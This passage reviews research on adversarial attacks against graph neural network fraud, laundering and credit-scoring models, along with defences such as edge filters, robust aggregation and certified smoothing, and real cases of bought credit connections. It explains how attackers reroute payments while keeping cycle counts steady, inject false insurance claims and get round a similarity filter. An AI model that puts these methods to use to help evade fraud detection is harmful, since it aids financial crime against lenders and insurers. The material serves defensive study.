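Data from an actual lender suggest that fraudsters may forge connections to hide from the lender rather than to borrow someone else's good reputation. *DGraph* (2022) describes a graph built from the emergency contacts that borrowers list. Fraudsters tended to list fewer contacts than other users, and the contacts they listed were less similar to them. The paper's explanation is that extra contacts don't help fraudsters get money, and that some may give false contacts to avoid being caught. This is an interpretation of patterns in the data, and *DGraph* doesn't test whether a false contact changes a score.

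### False links to better-rated banks

An experiment on credit ratings for banks is closer to the original example. Liu, Cheng and Jiang, in *Preventing Attacks in Interbank Credit Rating with Selective-aware Graph Neural Network* (2023), simulated banks that invent loans to or from better-rated banks. They used ten years of data on 14,272 banks a year, with ratings from A to D. Banks don't usually disclose whom they lend to, so the researchers inferred the edges by looking for a network with as few links as possible that matched each bank's total lending and borrowing. They therefore added the false links to a network that was partly estimated.

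The poisoning attack targeted randomly chosen banks. It added edges between them and better-rated banks, and moved their own financial figures towards those of the next rating up. The attacker needed to know the ratings but nothing about the model. At an attack rate of 25%, a GCN's accuracy in predicting the following year's ratings fell by between 3.1 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the year. In 2019, for example, it fell from 55.2% to 50.0%. The researchers' own model, designed to resist such attacks, lost between 1.7 and 4.1 points.

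These results don't show how many dishonest banks got a better rating. Liu and colleagues illustrate the attack with a D-rated bank that rises to C, but they report accuracy over all the test cases, which could fall because the poisoned data made the model worse at rating honest banks. The results also combine the effects of the false links and the false financial figures, so the links may have contributed very little. The paper is also inconsistent about which banks the false links connect. Its definition of the attack connects banks with the same rating, while its description of the experiment connects banks to better-rated ones.

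### Rerouting one payment at a time

The attacks described so far treat a connection as either present or absent. In a payment multigraph, a launderer might reroute only one of several payments between the same two accounts. Heijmans and colleagues developed an attack for this case.

Most earlier methods use an adjacency matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of accounts, which can't identify the individual payments between them. Heijmans and colleagues use an incidence matrix instead, with one row for each account and one column for each payment. Suppose Anna pays Ben twice and Carla once. With the rows in that order, the matrix is

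$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where −1 marks the sender and 1 the recipient. To send Anna's second payment to Carla instead of Ben, the attacker moves the 1 in the second column down a row. The first payment stays as it was.

To search for the most damaging changes, the attack uses fractions, much like the fractional edges in the previous section. Each payment $j$ has a probability $p_j$ of being rerouted, and each possible new recipient $i$ has a probability $Q_{ji}$ of receiving it. The entries become

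$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } i \text{ sends payment } j \\ 1 - p_j & \text{if } i \text{ is the original recipient} \\ p_j\,Q_{ji} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a payment has a 40% chance of moving, and Carla would then receive it three times out of four, the original recipient's entry is 0.6 and Carla's is 0.3. As before, the method adjusts the probabilities within the budget, then draws several sets of actual changes and keeps the worst. The senders, amounts, dates and total number of payments stay the same.

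#### Keeping the number of cycles constant

Rerouting thousands of payments could leave traces. In an earlier thesis, Heijmans points out that a defender who notices the tampering can stop the attack without relying on the GNN at all. The attack therefore includes a penalty for changing the number of short cycles, those of two or three payments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{2n}\left[(C_2 - C_2')^2 + (C_3 - C_3')^2\right]$$

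Here $n$ is the number of accounts, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are the numbers of two- and three-payment cycles before the attack, and $C_2'$ and $C_3'$ are the numbers afterwards. Multiple payments from one account to another count as one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about the penalty compared with the damage.

Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0 to just 0.05 brought the cycle counts much closer to their original values, while the detector's average score under attack rose by less than one point. A monitor that counts only short cycles would therefore give a bank little protection against this attack. The penalty applies only to the total counts, so the attack can break a cycle in one place and create one elsewhere. Heijmans and colleagues note that a monitor tracking other statistics might still detect the changes.

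#### Detecting patterns in artificial graphs

The first test used artificial graphs, each with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. A GNN predicted which of 11 patterns each account belonged to, including fan-in, scatter-gather and cycles of two to six payments. A white-box attacker could redirect any payment to any account. When the attacker could redirect up to 10% of all payments, or about 4,900, the macro PR-AUC (the average over the 11 patterns) fell from 99% to 80%.

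The PR-AUC for cycles of five and six payments dropped from nearly 100% to below 60%, while the PR-AUC for scatter-gather fell much less. This may be partly because redirecting any one payment breaks a long cycle. Random rerouting did much less damage to long cycles than the learned attack did. The attack never changes a payment's sender, so the number of payments each account sends stays the same.

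Part of the fall may come from changes in the correct answers rather than errors by the model. If someone reroutes a payment that completed a cycle, the accounts in that cycle may no longer belong to any cycle, and a model would be correct to classify them that way. The attack's formula compares the model's answers with the original labels, and Heijmans and colleagues don't mention recalculating the labels for this test. If they kept the old ones, the result combines both effects, which Gosch and colleagues try to separate.

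The researchers then used adversarial training, attacking the graph at every training step and training the model on the altered version. Under the same 10% attack, the macro PR-AUC rose from 80% to about 88%, and on unaltered graphs it stayed near 99%. Training against an attack budget of only 0.5% gave nearly the full benefit. The gain was slightly larger without the cycle penalty, at 9.4 points compared with 7.8, so the defence doesn't depend on the attacker trying to preserve cycles. But if the labels were out of date, part of the gain could come from teaching the model to ignore real changes.

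### When criminals can reroute only their own payments

A launderer can't redirect a stranger's rent payment, so in a second test Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker reroute only illicit payments, and only to accounts that send or receive at least one illicit payment. A rerouted payment still moves money between two criminal accounts, so its correct label stays the same, which avoids the problem with the first test.

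This test used two of the synthetic IBM datasets. The first had 1,611 illicit payments in its test period and 6,357 criminal accounts available as recipients, while the second had 802 payments and 5,304 accounts. The budget was a share of the illicit payments, so a 5% budget meant about 80 payments in the first dataset and 40 in the second. The test did not use the cycle penalty.

The PR-AUC fell by less than 5% of its original value when the attacker could reroute up to 5% of illicit payments, and by up to a fifth with larger budgets, which went up to half of those payments. A fall of a fifth would take a detector from 0.60 to 0.48. Random rerouting under the same rules did much less harm, so the attacker gained from choosing the payments and recipients carefully.

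The effect also depended on the model and the data. Heijmans and colleagues repeated the attack on a model that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, including the mean and the maximum. Rerouting half the illicit payments lowered its PR-AUC by about 3% on one dataset and about 24% on the other.

The attacker in this test has some powers that a real launderer is unlikely to have. It knows the model's weights, the entire payment graph and which payments are illicit. It can also coordinate thousands of criminal accounts, which in practice might belong to rival groups. The test doesn't require the money to reach a particular person, but a real launderer who reroutes a payment still has to get the money to the right person, which may take further payments that the detector can check.

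But real launderers can also change amounts and dates, open new accounts, add payments or send money through honest customers, all of which the test rules out. Heijmans and colleagues leave changes to amounts, dates and accounts for future work. The white-box attack they describe as a worst case is one only for criminals limited to rerouting existing payments among themselves.

Adversarial training helped in this test too. A model trained against a 20% budget lost about as much PR-AUC when the attacker rerouted half the illicit payments as the original model lost from random rerouting. The training changed ordinary performance by at most 1.3 percentage points in either direction. On one dataset, training against a 10% budget protected the model less well. The researchers used the same attack method in training and testing, so a criminal with a different method might do more damage.

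#### Why the choice of budget matters

The effect looks larger in the appendix, where the attacker can redirect anyone's payments. With a budget of 10% of all payments, the attack lowered PR-AUC by 39% to 70% across four datasets. Random rerouting alone lowered it by 19% to 64%, so much of the damage came from scrambling the graph. This budget also allows far more changes than one based on illicit payments alone.

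Adversarial training was also less attractive against this stronger attacker. It lowered the PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the adversarially trained model did worse than the original until the attacker rerouted more than 2% of all payments. A bank that trains its model to resist an unrealistic attack could therefore catch less laundering under normal conditions.

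### Hiding insurance fraud behind new claims

Insurance fraudsters may find it easier to create new records than to change existing ones. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, study gangs that add false claims to make their existing fraudulent claims look legitimate. The paper's node injection attack, MonTi, chooses the data and edges of all the new claims together so that they support one another.

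The researchers tested MonTi on 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, of which 1,264 were fraudulent. Experts at the company had decided which claims to link and which fraudulent claims to group into gangs. The company didn't allow the researchers to publish the details, so it is unclear what a fraudster would have to do to create a link. Naming the same doctor as another claim might be enough, or the fraudster might need the doctor's help.

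A gang in the test had five or six fraudulent claims on average. To hide them, MonTi could add an average of about 19 new claims with 130 edges, so the gang would have to file roughly three false claims for every one it wanted to protect. The success rate counts only the original claims that the model wrongly accepts, so it doesn't measure whether the insurer would catch the new ones.

Choi and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the weights of the insurer's model, but the attacker does know the whole claims graph and some of the labels, far more than most claimants could find out. In one set of tests, the attacker's surrogate had the same design as the insurer's model but different starting weights. In another, it was always a plain GCN.

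The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent claims that each model classified as honest.

| Insurer's model | No attack | Surrogate of the same design | GCN as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 27.72% | 99.47% | 99.47% |
| GraphSAGE | 13.70% | 60.97% | not reported |
| Graph attention network | 16.75% | 100.00% | not reported |
| CARE-GNN | 16.42% | 26.80% | 18.63% |
| PC-GNN | 16.17% | 20.64% | 19.78% |
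| GAGA | 15.68% | 35.03% | 27.25% |

The plain GCN failed almost completely, and learned attention weights gave no protection. The three specialised fraud detectors resisted the attack much better, especially when the attacker had to prepare it on a GCN. Choi and colleagues attribute this to how the detectors treat neighbours. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN favour neighbours that resemble the account being scored, which may filter out some of the false claims, and GAGA puts new claims in its unlabelled group.

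Using a surrogate with a different design from the target sometimes strengthened the attack. Without an attack, CARE-GNN missed 29.8% of the fake reviews on Yelp. An attack prepared on another copy of CARE-GNN raised this only to 31.9%, but one prepared on a plain GCN raised it to 55.6%. PC-GNN showed the same pattern. CARE-GNN's method of choosing neighbours may make it hard to calculate which changes would do the most harm, so a simpler surrogate may give the attacker better guidance. Whatever the reason, an insurer can't assume that keeping its model's design secret will protect it.

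The attack had almost no effect on claims outside the gang. On the insurance data, CARE-GNN misclassified 0.52% of them both before and after the attack. An insurer that checked only its model's overall error rate would probably not notice that one gang had escaped detection.

#### Larger gangs and larger budgets

Choi and colleagues also report that larger gangs are harder to catch, but they measured this on news articles rather than insurance claims. In that graph, an edge joins two articles if several people shared both on Twitter, and a "gang" is a set of fake articles shared by the same user. They measured a gang's size by counting its articles and their direct neighbours.

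The attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate on fake articles from 48% to 59% for groups of up to ten, and from 55% to 99% for groups of more than 1,000. GAGA did better, but its miss rate still rose from 16% to 28% for the smallest groups and from 29% to 56% for the largest.

Size alone may not explain this difference, because larger groups also had larger budgets. The smallest groups could add one new article each, and the largest could add about 50 or more. Giving larger groups bigger budgets isn't unreasonable, since a real gang with more members may well have more resources. But the experiment can't show whether a large gang would still be harder to catch if it could add only as many articles as a small one.

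On the news data, the researchers also tested how much the attack depends on its choice of edges and on the fake articles' data. When they replaced MonTi's chosen edges with random ones, the attack kept about three quarters of its effect on CARE-GNN and four fifths on GAGA. When they instead copied the fake articles' data from random real articles, it kept about three quarters of its effect on CARE-GNN but less than a fifth on GAGA. Against GAGA, then, the fake articles' data mattered much more than where the articles were connected. An insurer might learn more from checking whether new claims are genuine than from looking for unusual links among them.

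### Comparing the experiments

The four studies differ in what the attacker knows and can change, and in how they measure success. The two tests by Heijmans and colleagues have separate rows because their budgets mean different things.

| Study | Data | Attacker's knowledge | Permitted change | Budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | One day of e-commerce transactions, 2.4 million nodes | The model's decisions | Delete an edge within two steps | One edge per case | Accuracy fell from 88.67% to 85.43% |
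| Heijmans and colleagues, pattern test | Artificial graphs with about 49,000 payments | Model, graph and labels | Redirect any payment to any account | 10% of all payments | Macro PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80% |
| Heijmans and colleagues, laundering test | Two synthetic bank datasets with 5.1 and 6.9 million payments | Model, graph and labels | Redirect illicit payments among criminal accounts | Up to 50% of illicit payments | PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth, but by under 5% at budgets up to 5% |
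| Choi and colleagues | 122,792 insurance claims | Graph, some labels and a surrogate | Add false claims with edges | On average 19 claims and 130 edges per gang | GCN missed 99.47% of gang claims, up from 27.72%; specialised detectors missed 19% to 27% with a GCN surrogate, up from about 16% |
| Liu and colleagues | 14,272 banks a year, with inferred lending links | Banks' ratings | Add links to other banks and alter financial figures | Attack rate of up to 25% | GCN accuracy fell by 3.1 to 6.0 points |

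The attacks' effects can't be ranked against one another because the insurance figures count only the fraudulent claims the attacker is trying to hide, while the interbank figures cover all the banks in the test, including those that gained nothing from the attack. PR-AUC also doesn't measure how many criminals escape, which depends on how many alerts the bank investigates. If a bank can check 100 payments a week, a launderer only needs to push a payment out of the 100 ranked most suspicious, which might barely change the PR-AUC.

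The budgets also leave out the money and effort a real attacker would have to spend. The insurance test counts every new claim the same, whether it would take a false name on a form or a dishonest doctor. The laundering test ignores the money lost if the new recipient of a rerouted payment keeps it. An attack that changes few edges could therefore be unprofitable, while one that changes more could be worth repeating if those edges are easy and inexpensive to forge.

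None of these experiments measures how many links a borrower like the shopkeeper would need to get approved. A lender could find out from its own records, without an elaborate attack. It could take applicants its model rejects, add one, two or three small payments between each of them and existing good customers, and count how many would now be approved. It could then compare that number with the cost of arranging the payments, to estimate how much money the scheme would take in the example that researchers have repeated since 2018.

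## Defence experiments and provable limits

A lender can defend against forged connections, such as three small payments that can get a rejected applicant approved, by changing its model or which connections it counts. Adversarial training, which helped the payment models in the previous section, changes only how a model learns. Other defences remove suspicious edges, limit the influence of unusual neighbours or learn a cleaner graph. Many of these work well only against attackers who do not plan around them.

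### Removing suspicious edges

The simplest filter deletes edges between accounts that have little in common. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, describe one called Jaccard-GCN, which measures how alike two accounts are by

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|F_u \cap F_v|}{|F_u \cup F_v|}$$

where $F_u$ is the set of characteristics recorded for account $u$. Two traders with six characteristics each, four of them shared, have a similarity of 4/8 = 0.5. If the shopkeeper shares only one with a salaried customer, their similarity is 1/11 = 0.09. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would delete that link before training.

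GNNGuard makes a similar comparison in every round of message passing. It uses the accounts' current numbers, so it can take account of what earlier rounds added. The steps are to compute the cosine similarity of each connected pair,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}$$

then cut the edges with low similarity, and smooth the result from one round to the next so that it doesn't jump.

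*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports over 453,000 experiments re-testing seven attacks. GNNGuard was the best defence on citation networks. On one network, changing a single edge per target made an undefended GCN misclassify between 13% and 32% of the targets, depending on the attack. With GNNGuard, it misclassified 6% to 8%.

On Chameleon, a graph where connected nodes tend to differ, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero because it deleted every edge. The test used only nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a model that ignores connections always scores zero. If a lender's filter deleted every edge, forged connections couldn't affect the lender's model, but the model couldn't use real connections either.

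#### Scoring each edge for suspicion

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, rank individual edges by how suspicious they look, which also gives an investigator somewhere to start. Their method has four steps:

1. A link-prediction model estimates how plausible each existing edge is, and the least plausible half are set aside.
2. The method takes the two-step neighbourhood of every node as a small graph. If forged edges are rare, most of these small graphs contain none.
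3. A second model learns to rebuild the small graphs one edge at a time. Edges that it considers unlikely get a high suspicion score.
4. For edges between well-connected nodes, the method also looks for neighbourhoods that mix unusually many classes.

The last step is there because forged edges can make one another look normal. If an account has three honest neighbours, one forged link to a fraudster stands out, but if someone links the account to three fraudsters, each new link resembles the other two.

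Averaged over three datasets, the ROC-AUC for finding forged edges was 0.861 when the attacker added one edge and 0.755 when the attacker could give the target as many new edges as it already had. At 0.755, in a graph with a million honest edges, about 245,000 of them would on average look more suspicious than a forged one, which is far too many to investigate.

One of the datasets came from a company's transaction-monitoring system, but its 719 nodes are rules rather than accounts, and an edge means that two rules are often triggered together. Xu and colleagues achieved an ROC-AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 on this dataset when they used the detector best suited to each attack. An older measure that only counts the short paths between two nodes scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Either measure could also flag an honest newcomer, whose first payments often go to people she has no other connection to.

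### Aggregation that resists outliers

A model can also keep every edge and replace the mean with something closer to a median. The Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues first finds the median of the neighbours' values, separately for each of the $d$ numbers that describe a node. It then measures each neighbour's distance $c_v$ from that median and gives the neighbour the weight

$$s_v = \frac{\exp\left(-c_v / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(-c_u / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}$$

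The result is the weighted average. The setting $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall with distance, and a very large $T$ gives the ordinary mean.

The table shows this for the shopkeeper, whose own risk of 0.8 is combined with neighbours' risks of 0.7 and 0.9. Each new link is to a customer with a risk of 0.1, and $T$ is 0.2.

| New links | Mean | Median | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
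| 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The Soft Median barely changes with the first two links, then drops sharply with the third. She needs three links to get below the 0.5 cut-off, the same number as with the mean, and ends up looking safer than she would with the mean.

This fits the guarantee that Geisler and colleagues prove. The Soft Median has a breakdown point of 0.5, so an attacker must control about half of the values to push the result arbitrarily far, whereas one extreme value is enough with a mean. But a risk score can't go below 0, which limits the harm an extreme value can do even to a mean, and an applicant with three values can reach half by adding only three more. An applicant with 30 values, all above the cut-off and averaging 0.8, would need 30 forged links with a median instead of 23 with a mean.

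The method helped more in experiments than this example suggests. Real models compare many numbers per node, so a forged neighbour has more ways to look unusual. On a citation network, an attack that changed 10% of the edges cut a GCN's accuracy from 83% to 65%, but cut one Soft Median model's only from 82% to 77%. On the graph of 111 million nodes, when an attacker could change a quarter as many edges as the target had, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against the ordinary model and 30% against the Soft Median version. Geisler and colleagues still warn that their defence, like most, can give a false sense of robustness.

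### Relearning the graph

A model can learn a corrected version of the whole graph while it learns to detect fraud, instead of judging edges one at a time. Wu, Liu and colleagues presented a model of this kind, GLSGNN, in *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks* (2024). They tested it on fraud data, which few designers of defences have done.

GLSGNN starts from the adjacency matrix $A$ and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns:

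$$A = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

A pattern with a large $\sigma_i$ accounts for much of the graph, such as a big group of claims from one clinic. Many earlier defences keep only the largest patterns, on the theory that forged edges mostly show up in the small ones, but this also discards real detail. GLSGNN starts with all the patterns and adjusts them during training. It then multiplies them back together and sets any negative entries to zero, which gives a new graph whose edges vary in strength. A two-layer attention network scores the nodes on this graph.

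Training minimises four terms together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \alpha \|\tilde{A}\|_F + \beta\, \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde{A}_{ij}(y_i - y_j)^2 + \gamma \|\tilde{A} - A\|_F$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is the learned graph and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the cross-entropy penalty for wrong predictions. The second favours a sparse graph, since fraudsters who add links make it denser. The third penalises links between nodes with different labels, where $y$ is 1 for fraudulent nodes and 0 for honest ones. The last keeps the learned graph close to the recorded one. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.0005 and $\gamma$ to 0.1.

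#### Whether same-class links are the right thing to reward

The third term seems well suited to countering disguise. A fraudster who links to honest customers creates the edges this term penalises, and if the fraudster is already labelled as one, weakening those edges makes the fraud easier for the model to learn.

The term can fail on fraudsters nobody has caught. Suppose a hidden fraudster is linked to four honest accounts and one known fraudster. If the model classifies the hidden fraudster as honest, the term penalises only the link to the known fraudster, which is the best evidence against the account. CARE-GNN has the same weakness when its first prediction is wrong. The formula also sums over all nodes, but the paper doesn't explain which labels it uses for the nodes the model is supposed to classify.

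In practice the same-class term may be too weak to do much good or harm. With the published weights, deleting one link between a fraudulent and an honest claim lowers the third term by 0.0005 but raises the fourth by about 0.14. The fourth term grows only with the square root of the number of deletions, so the increase per link is smaller when many are deleted at once. Even so, the reduction would exceed the increase only after 80,000 deletions, and the insurance graph in the test has 89,218 edges. On that graph the classification objective probably drives most of the changes. Removing all three extra terms lowered the AUC by 2.9%, but Wu and colleagues didn't test the same-class term alone.

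#### The simulated attack

The insurance data contain 13,643 medical claims, 5,141 of them fraudulent. An edge joins two claims from the same provider or patient within a set period. To simulate a poisoning attack, the researchers selected some fraudulent claims at random and changed figures that a fraudster could control, such as the reimbursement, to values typical of honest claims. They also replaced each selected claim's provider with that of a random honest claim, which gave it new neighbours. The second dataset, of Amazon reviewers, has 11,944 users and 4.4 million edges. The researchers poisoned it by adding false edges directly.

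The table shows the ROC-AUC at each attack rate. GAT is an ordinary graph attention network without a defence.

| Data and model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, GLSGNN | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Insurance, GAT | 0.688 | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.687 | 0.685 | 0.686 |
| Amazon, GLSGNN | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.965 |
| Amazon, GAT | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.886 | 0.910 | 0.889 | 0.883 |

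GLSGNN's performance hardly changes under attack, but on the insurance data neither does the undefended network's, so those results can't show that the defence works. They do show that GLSGNN is a better detector on these data, with or without an attack. On the Amazon data, where the undefended network lost about three points, a rival defence called RT-GCN had a higher AUC than GLSGNN at four of the six attack rates.

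The attack is weak because it picks honest providers at random instead of searching for the changes that would fool GLSGNN. Choi and colleagues did such a search against other detectors when they hid insurance gangs behind false claims. The AUC covers all the test claims, so it doesn't show how many of the disguised ones went undetected.

Size is another obstacle, because the learned graph can have a connection strength for every pair of nodes. For 13,643 claims, that is 186 million entries. Wu and colleagues used only part of the insurance data because their computing resources were limited. A bank with 100 million clients would need $10^{16}$ entries.

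### Attackers who know the defence

Most researchers test a defence by preparing an attack on an ordinary GCN and applying it to the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that this test is far too easy to pass. They sorted 49 published defences into types, chose seven popular defences to cover the range, and designed an attack for each. Their attacker knows the model, its weights, the data and the defence.

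Robustness, measured by summarising accuracy over a range of attack budgets, was on average 40% lower than in the usual kind of test. When the attacker tried to cause errors across the whole graph, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. Two kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. SVD-GCN, which keeps only the largest patterns in the graph, did worst. On one citation network, changing 2% of the edges cut its accuracy to below 24%.

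A filter can be easy to get round. An attacker who knows that Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar accounts adds only links that pass its similarity threshold. The researchers took about half an hour to produce a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN, compared with three days for SVD-GCN. The shopkeeper could get round the filter by looking for good payers who also run small shops, though she would have fewer people to choose from.

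*GPromptShield* (2026) explains that many defences look for one property that sets forged edges apart, so they miss forged edges that don't show it. As an alternative, it describes training a detector on many generated forgeries and treating anything unlike the original edges as suspect. But this detector may still miss forgeries unlike those it was trained on.

These results may overstate the danger to a lender because an applicant can rarely delete edges, a tactic that Mujkanovic and colleagues found disproportionately useful against GNNGuard and the Soft Median. The tests also used small citation networks. A more relevant test would give the attacker full knowledge of the defence but allow only new payments.

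Later tests haven't settled the matter. Ngo's team gave attackers little knowledge of the defences, so its good results for GNNGuard don't contradict the earlier ones. A crude attack that picks edges using only each node's data and number of links was the most damaging in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models. The sophisticated attacks had probably lost their advantage because they were aimed at the wrong model. In *EDoG*, the attacker knew the detector and chose from the quarter of possible edges that the detector rated least suspicious. That restriction cut the success rate of one-edge attacks on the company's rule graph from 24.6% to 14.6%. An attacker who searched for edges that both fooled the model and escaped the detector might do better.

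*RGDM* (2026) tests a defence that adds generated graph structures before training. The attacker knew about the defence and could alter 25% of the edges in the finished graph. On one citation network, the addition improved on an existing defence by 3.9%. The paper notes that this result holds only for the attacks it tested at that 25% limit and isn't a provable guarantee of robustness.

### What a certificate guarantees

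A certificate avoids the question of whether someone will invent a better attack. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, obtain one by randomised smoothing, which works with any graph model:

1. Take the list of all accounts that the applicant could be linked to, and mark each one as linked or not.
2. Keep each mark with probability $\beta$ and flip it otherwise. With $\beta = 0.7$, three marks in ten change.
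3. Run the model on the altered graph and record its answer.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and give the answer with the most votes.

The guarantee follows from how little a few forged links can change the random graphs. Suppose there are two possible answers, $\beta$ is 0.7, and an attacker forges one link. The mark for that link has its original value in 70% of the random graphs made from the true data and 30% of those made from the attacked data. All other marks have the same probabilities in both sets.

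Let $p$ be the share of votes for the correct answer before the attack. In the worst case, as many of those votes as possible come from graphs in which the mark has its original value, because those graphs become rarer. If $p$ is above 0.7, the share that must remain after the attack is

$$0.3 + (p - 0.7) \times \frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

This stays above one half if $p$ is greater than about 0.79, so no single link can change the answer if more than about 79% of the votes agree. The threshold rises to about 91% for three links and 97% for five. In practice the lender estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small stated chance of error. Wang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, so nobody can certify a larger budget with this kind of noise without knowing more about the model.

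#### How large the certified budgets are

On a citation network with seven subjects, the smoothed GCN classified 55% of papers correctly with a guarantee that changing any five links would not change the classification. The figure was 50% for ten links and 49% for 15. These results used 50,000 random graphs, which would be a lot of computing for each loan application.

The random changes behind the guarantee also obscure the real links. The network has 2,708 papers with about four links each, and flipping 30% of the marks gives the target paper about 800 random links, so its real ones can have little influence. At $\beta = 0.5$ the links are completely random, so forging links can't change the answer, but the real ones carry no information. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier method designed for sparse graphs, which can add links less often than it removes them. That keeps the random graphs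 more realistic, but it probably weakens the guarantee against added links, which are the kind a borrower would forge.

A certificate's guarantee is stated as a number of links, so its value depends on what each link costs to make. A guarantee covering fifteen links would stop the shopkeeper, who needs three. But if any transfer counts as a link, an attacker can exceed that limit with sixteen one-cent transfers, which cost 16 cents in total. If the lender ignores transfers below €10, the same attack ties up €160 until the recipients send it back. The insurance gangs in the previous section could add 130 links on average.

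A certified model can also be over-robust, because it keeps its answer even if the fifteen new links are to real customers.

### Controls outside the model

A lender can use controls that make links harder to forge before a model uses them. Bahi points out that a real attacker may have less freedom to rewrite edges than many experiments assume, and these controls try to reduce that freedom further. None of the defence studies above measured their effect, so the evidence comes from other work and is mostly indirect.

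A lender can verify a link by asking for proof of the relationship, such as an invoice and a delivery note. It can check only the links its decision depends on, which it finds by removing the applicant's most helpful connections and seeing whether the decision changes. For the shopkeeper, those would be the three new links. A newcomer has few links to check, but if she trades in cash with neighbours, she may have no documents to prove them.

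Weighting links by age makes a forger wait. If a link's weight rises steadily from 0 to 1 over its first year, the shopkeeper's three new links count for a twelfth each after one month, and her score is 0.75. She would need 28 such links to be approved at that point, or she could wait until the three were more than nine months old.

The same age rule also delays honest applicants. Suppose a woman who has just moved to town has a risk of 0.8 based on her own thin record, and three real trading partners with a risk of 0.1 each. With full weights, she would score 0.28 and get the loan. After one month under the age rule, she scores 0.66 and is refused. She has to wait until her links are more than three months old, which is still a shorter wait than the forger's because she has no bad connections to outweigh.

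Weighting connections by cost has the best support from real loans. On Prosper, a friend's support was informative only when the friend put money into the loan. But two friends could fund each other at no net cost, so a lender should count the money that stays with the recipient instead of the total that changes hands. This favours people with larger businesses, because a newcomer's small payments would count for little even if they were all real.

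Requiring both sides to confirm a link stops an applicant from creating one just by sending a stranger one cent. The closest data on how often people confirm comes from the social network Renren, where real users accepted 26% of requests from fake accounts and 79% of requests from genuine ones. At the 79% rate, an honest newcomer with three real contacts would have only about a 49% chance that all three confirm, if each decides independently. People might take more care over a credit reference than over a friend request, which would help against requests from strangers but would not stop a good customer whom the applicant has paid to confirm the link.

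## Field evidence that people forge or buy connections

By 2007, American borrowers were paying strangers to add them to credit card accounts, which could bring years of good payment history into the borrowers' own credit files. The scores they hoped to raise are each calculated from one person's file, without the message passing between people that a graph neural network uses. But the buyers still paid for a link because it counted toward their scores, much as the shopkeeper might pay a good customer to confirm one.

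### Renting a place on a stranger's credit card

A cardholder in the United States can name another person as an authorised user, who may spend on the card but does not have to pay the bill. Federal Reserve Board economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None is Due* how companies turned this into a business called piggybacking. A borrower paid a company to find a willing cardholder, who got part of the fee. The borrower never received the card or its number. The card issuer reported the new user to the credit bureaus, which keep the files used to calculate credit scores. The account's history then appeared in the borrower's file, including the years before the borrower was added.

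Suppose a woman has one card, opened a year ago, with a $1,000 limit and an $800 balance. She is using 80% of her available credit, which tends to lower a score. She then joins an account that a stranger opened 16 years ago, with a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance. Her oldest account is now 16 years old, and she appears to be using only 5% of her credit. For somebody who owes $40,000 on a combined limit of $50,000, joining the same account lowers the figure only from 80% to 62%. Simple averaging over neighbours has the same weakness, because one added neighbour shifts the average more when there are few others.

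FICO, the best-known American credit score, traditionally gave these accounts the same weight as a person's own. One reason was Regulation B, a 1975 Federal Reserve rule that followed complaints from women whose joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. It requires lenders to consider any history they have of an applicant as an authorised user of a spouse's account. Credit files generally did not show which authorised users were spouses, so lenders might have to count all authorised-user accounts to avoid leaving out those of spouses.

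The trade seems to have met two of Wei and colleagues' conditions for a market in connections. Lenders could not tell which connections were between strangers, and sellers risked little because a buyer without the card could not run up debts on it.

### How much a bought account could add

Avery and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation. They used a representative sample of credit records from June 2003, of which 232,467 contained enough information to score, and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. The model scores people from 0 to 100 by rank, so someone with a score of 60 ranks above about 60% of people. They added one old, spotless account to each record, with a high limit and almost no debt, like the stranger's in the example above.

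The average score rose by 6.9 points. People with no more than two accounts of their own gained far more, rising from 44.6 to 64.0 on average. Those whose oldest account was less than two years old rose from 37.9 to 60.3. These are changes in rank, not FICO points.

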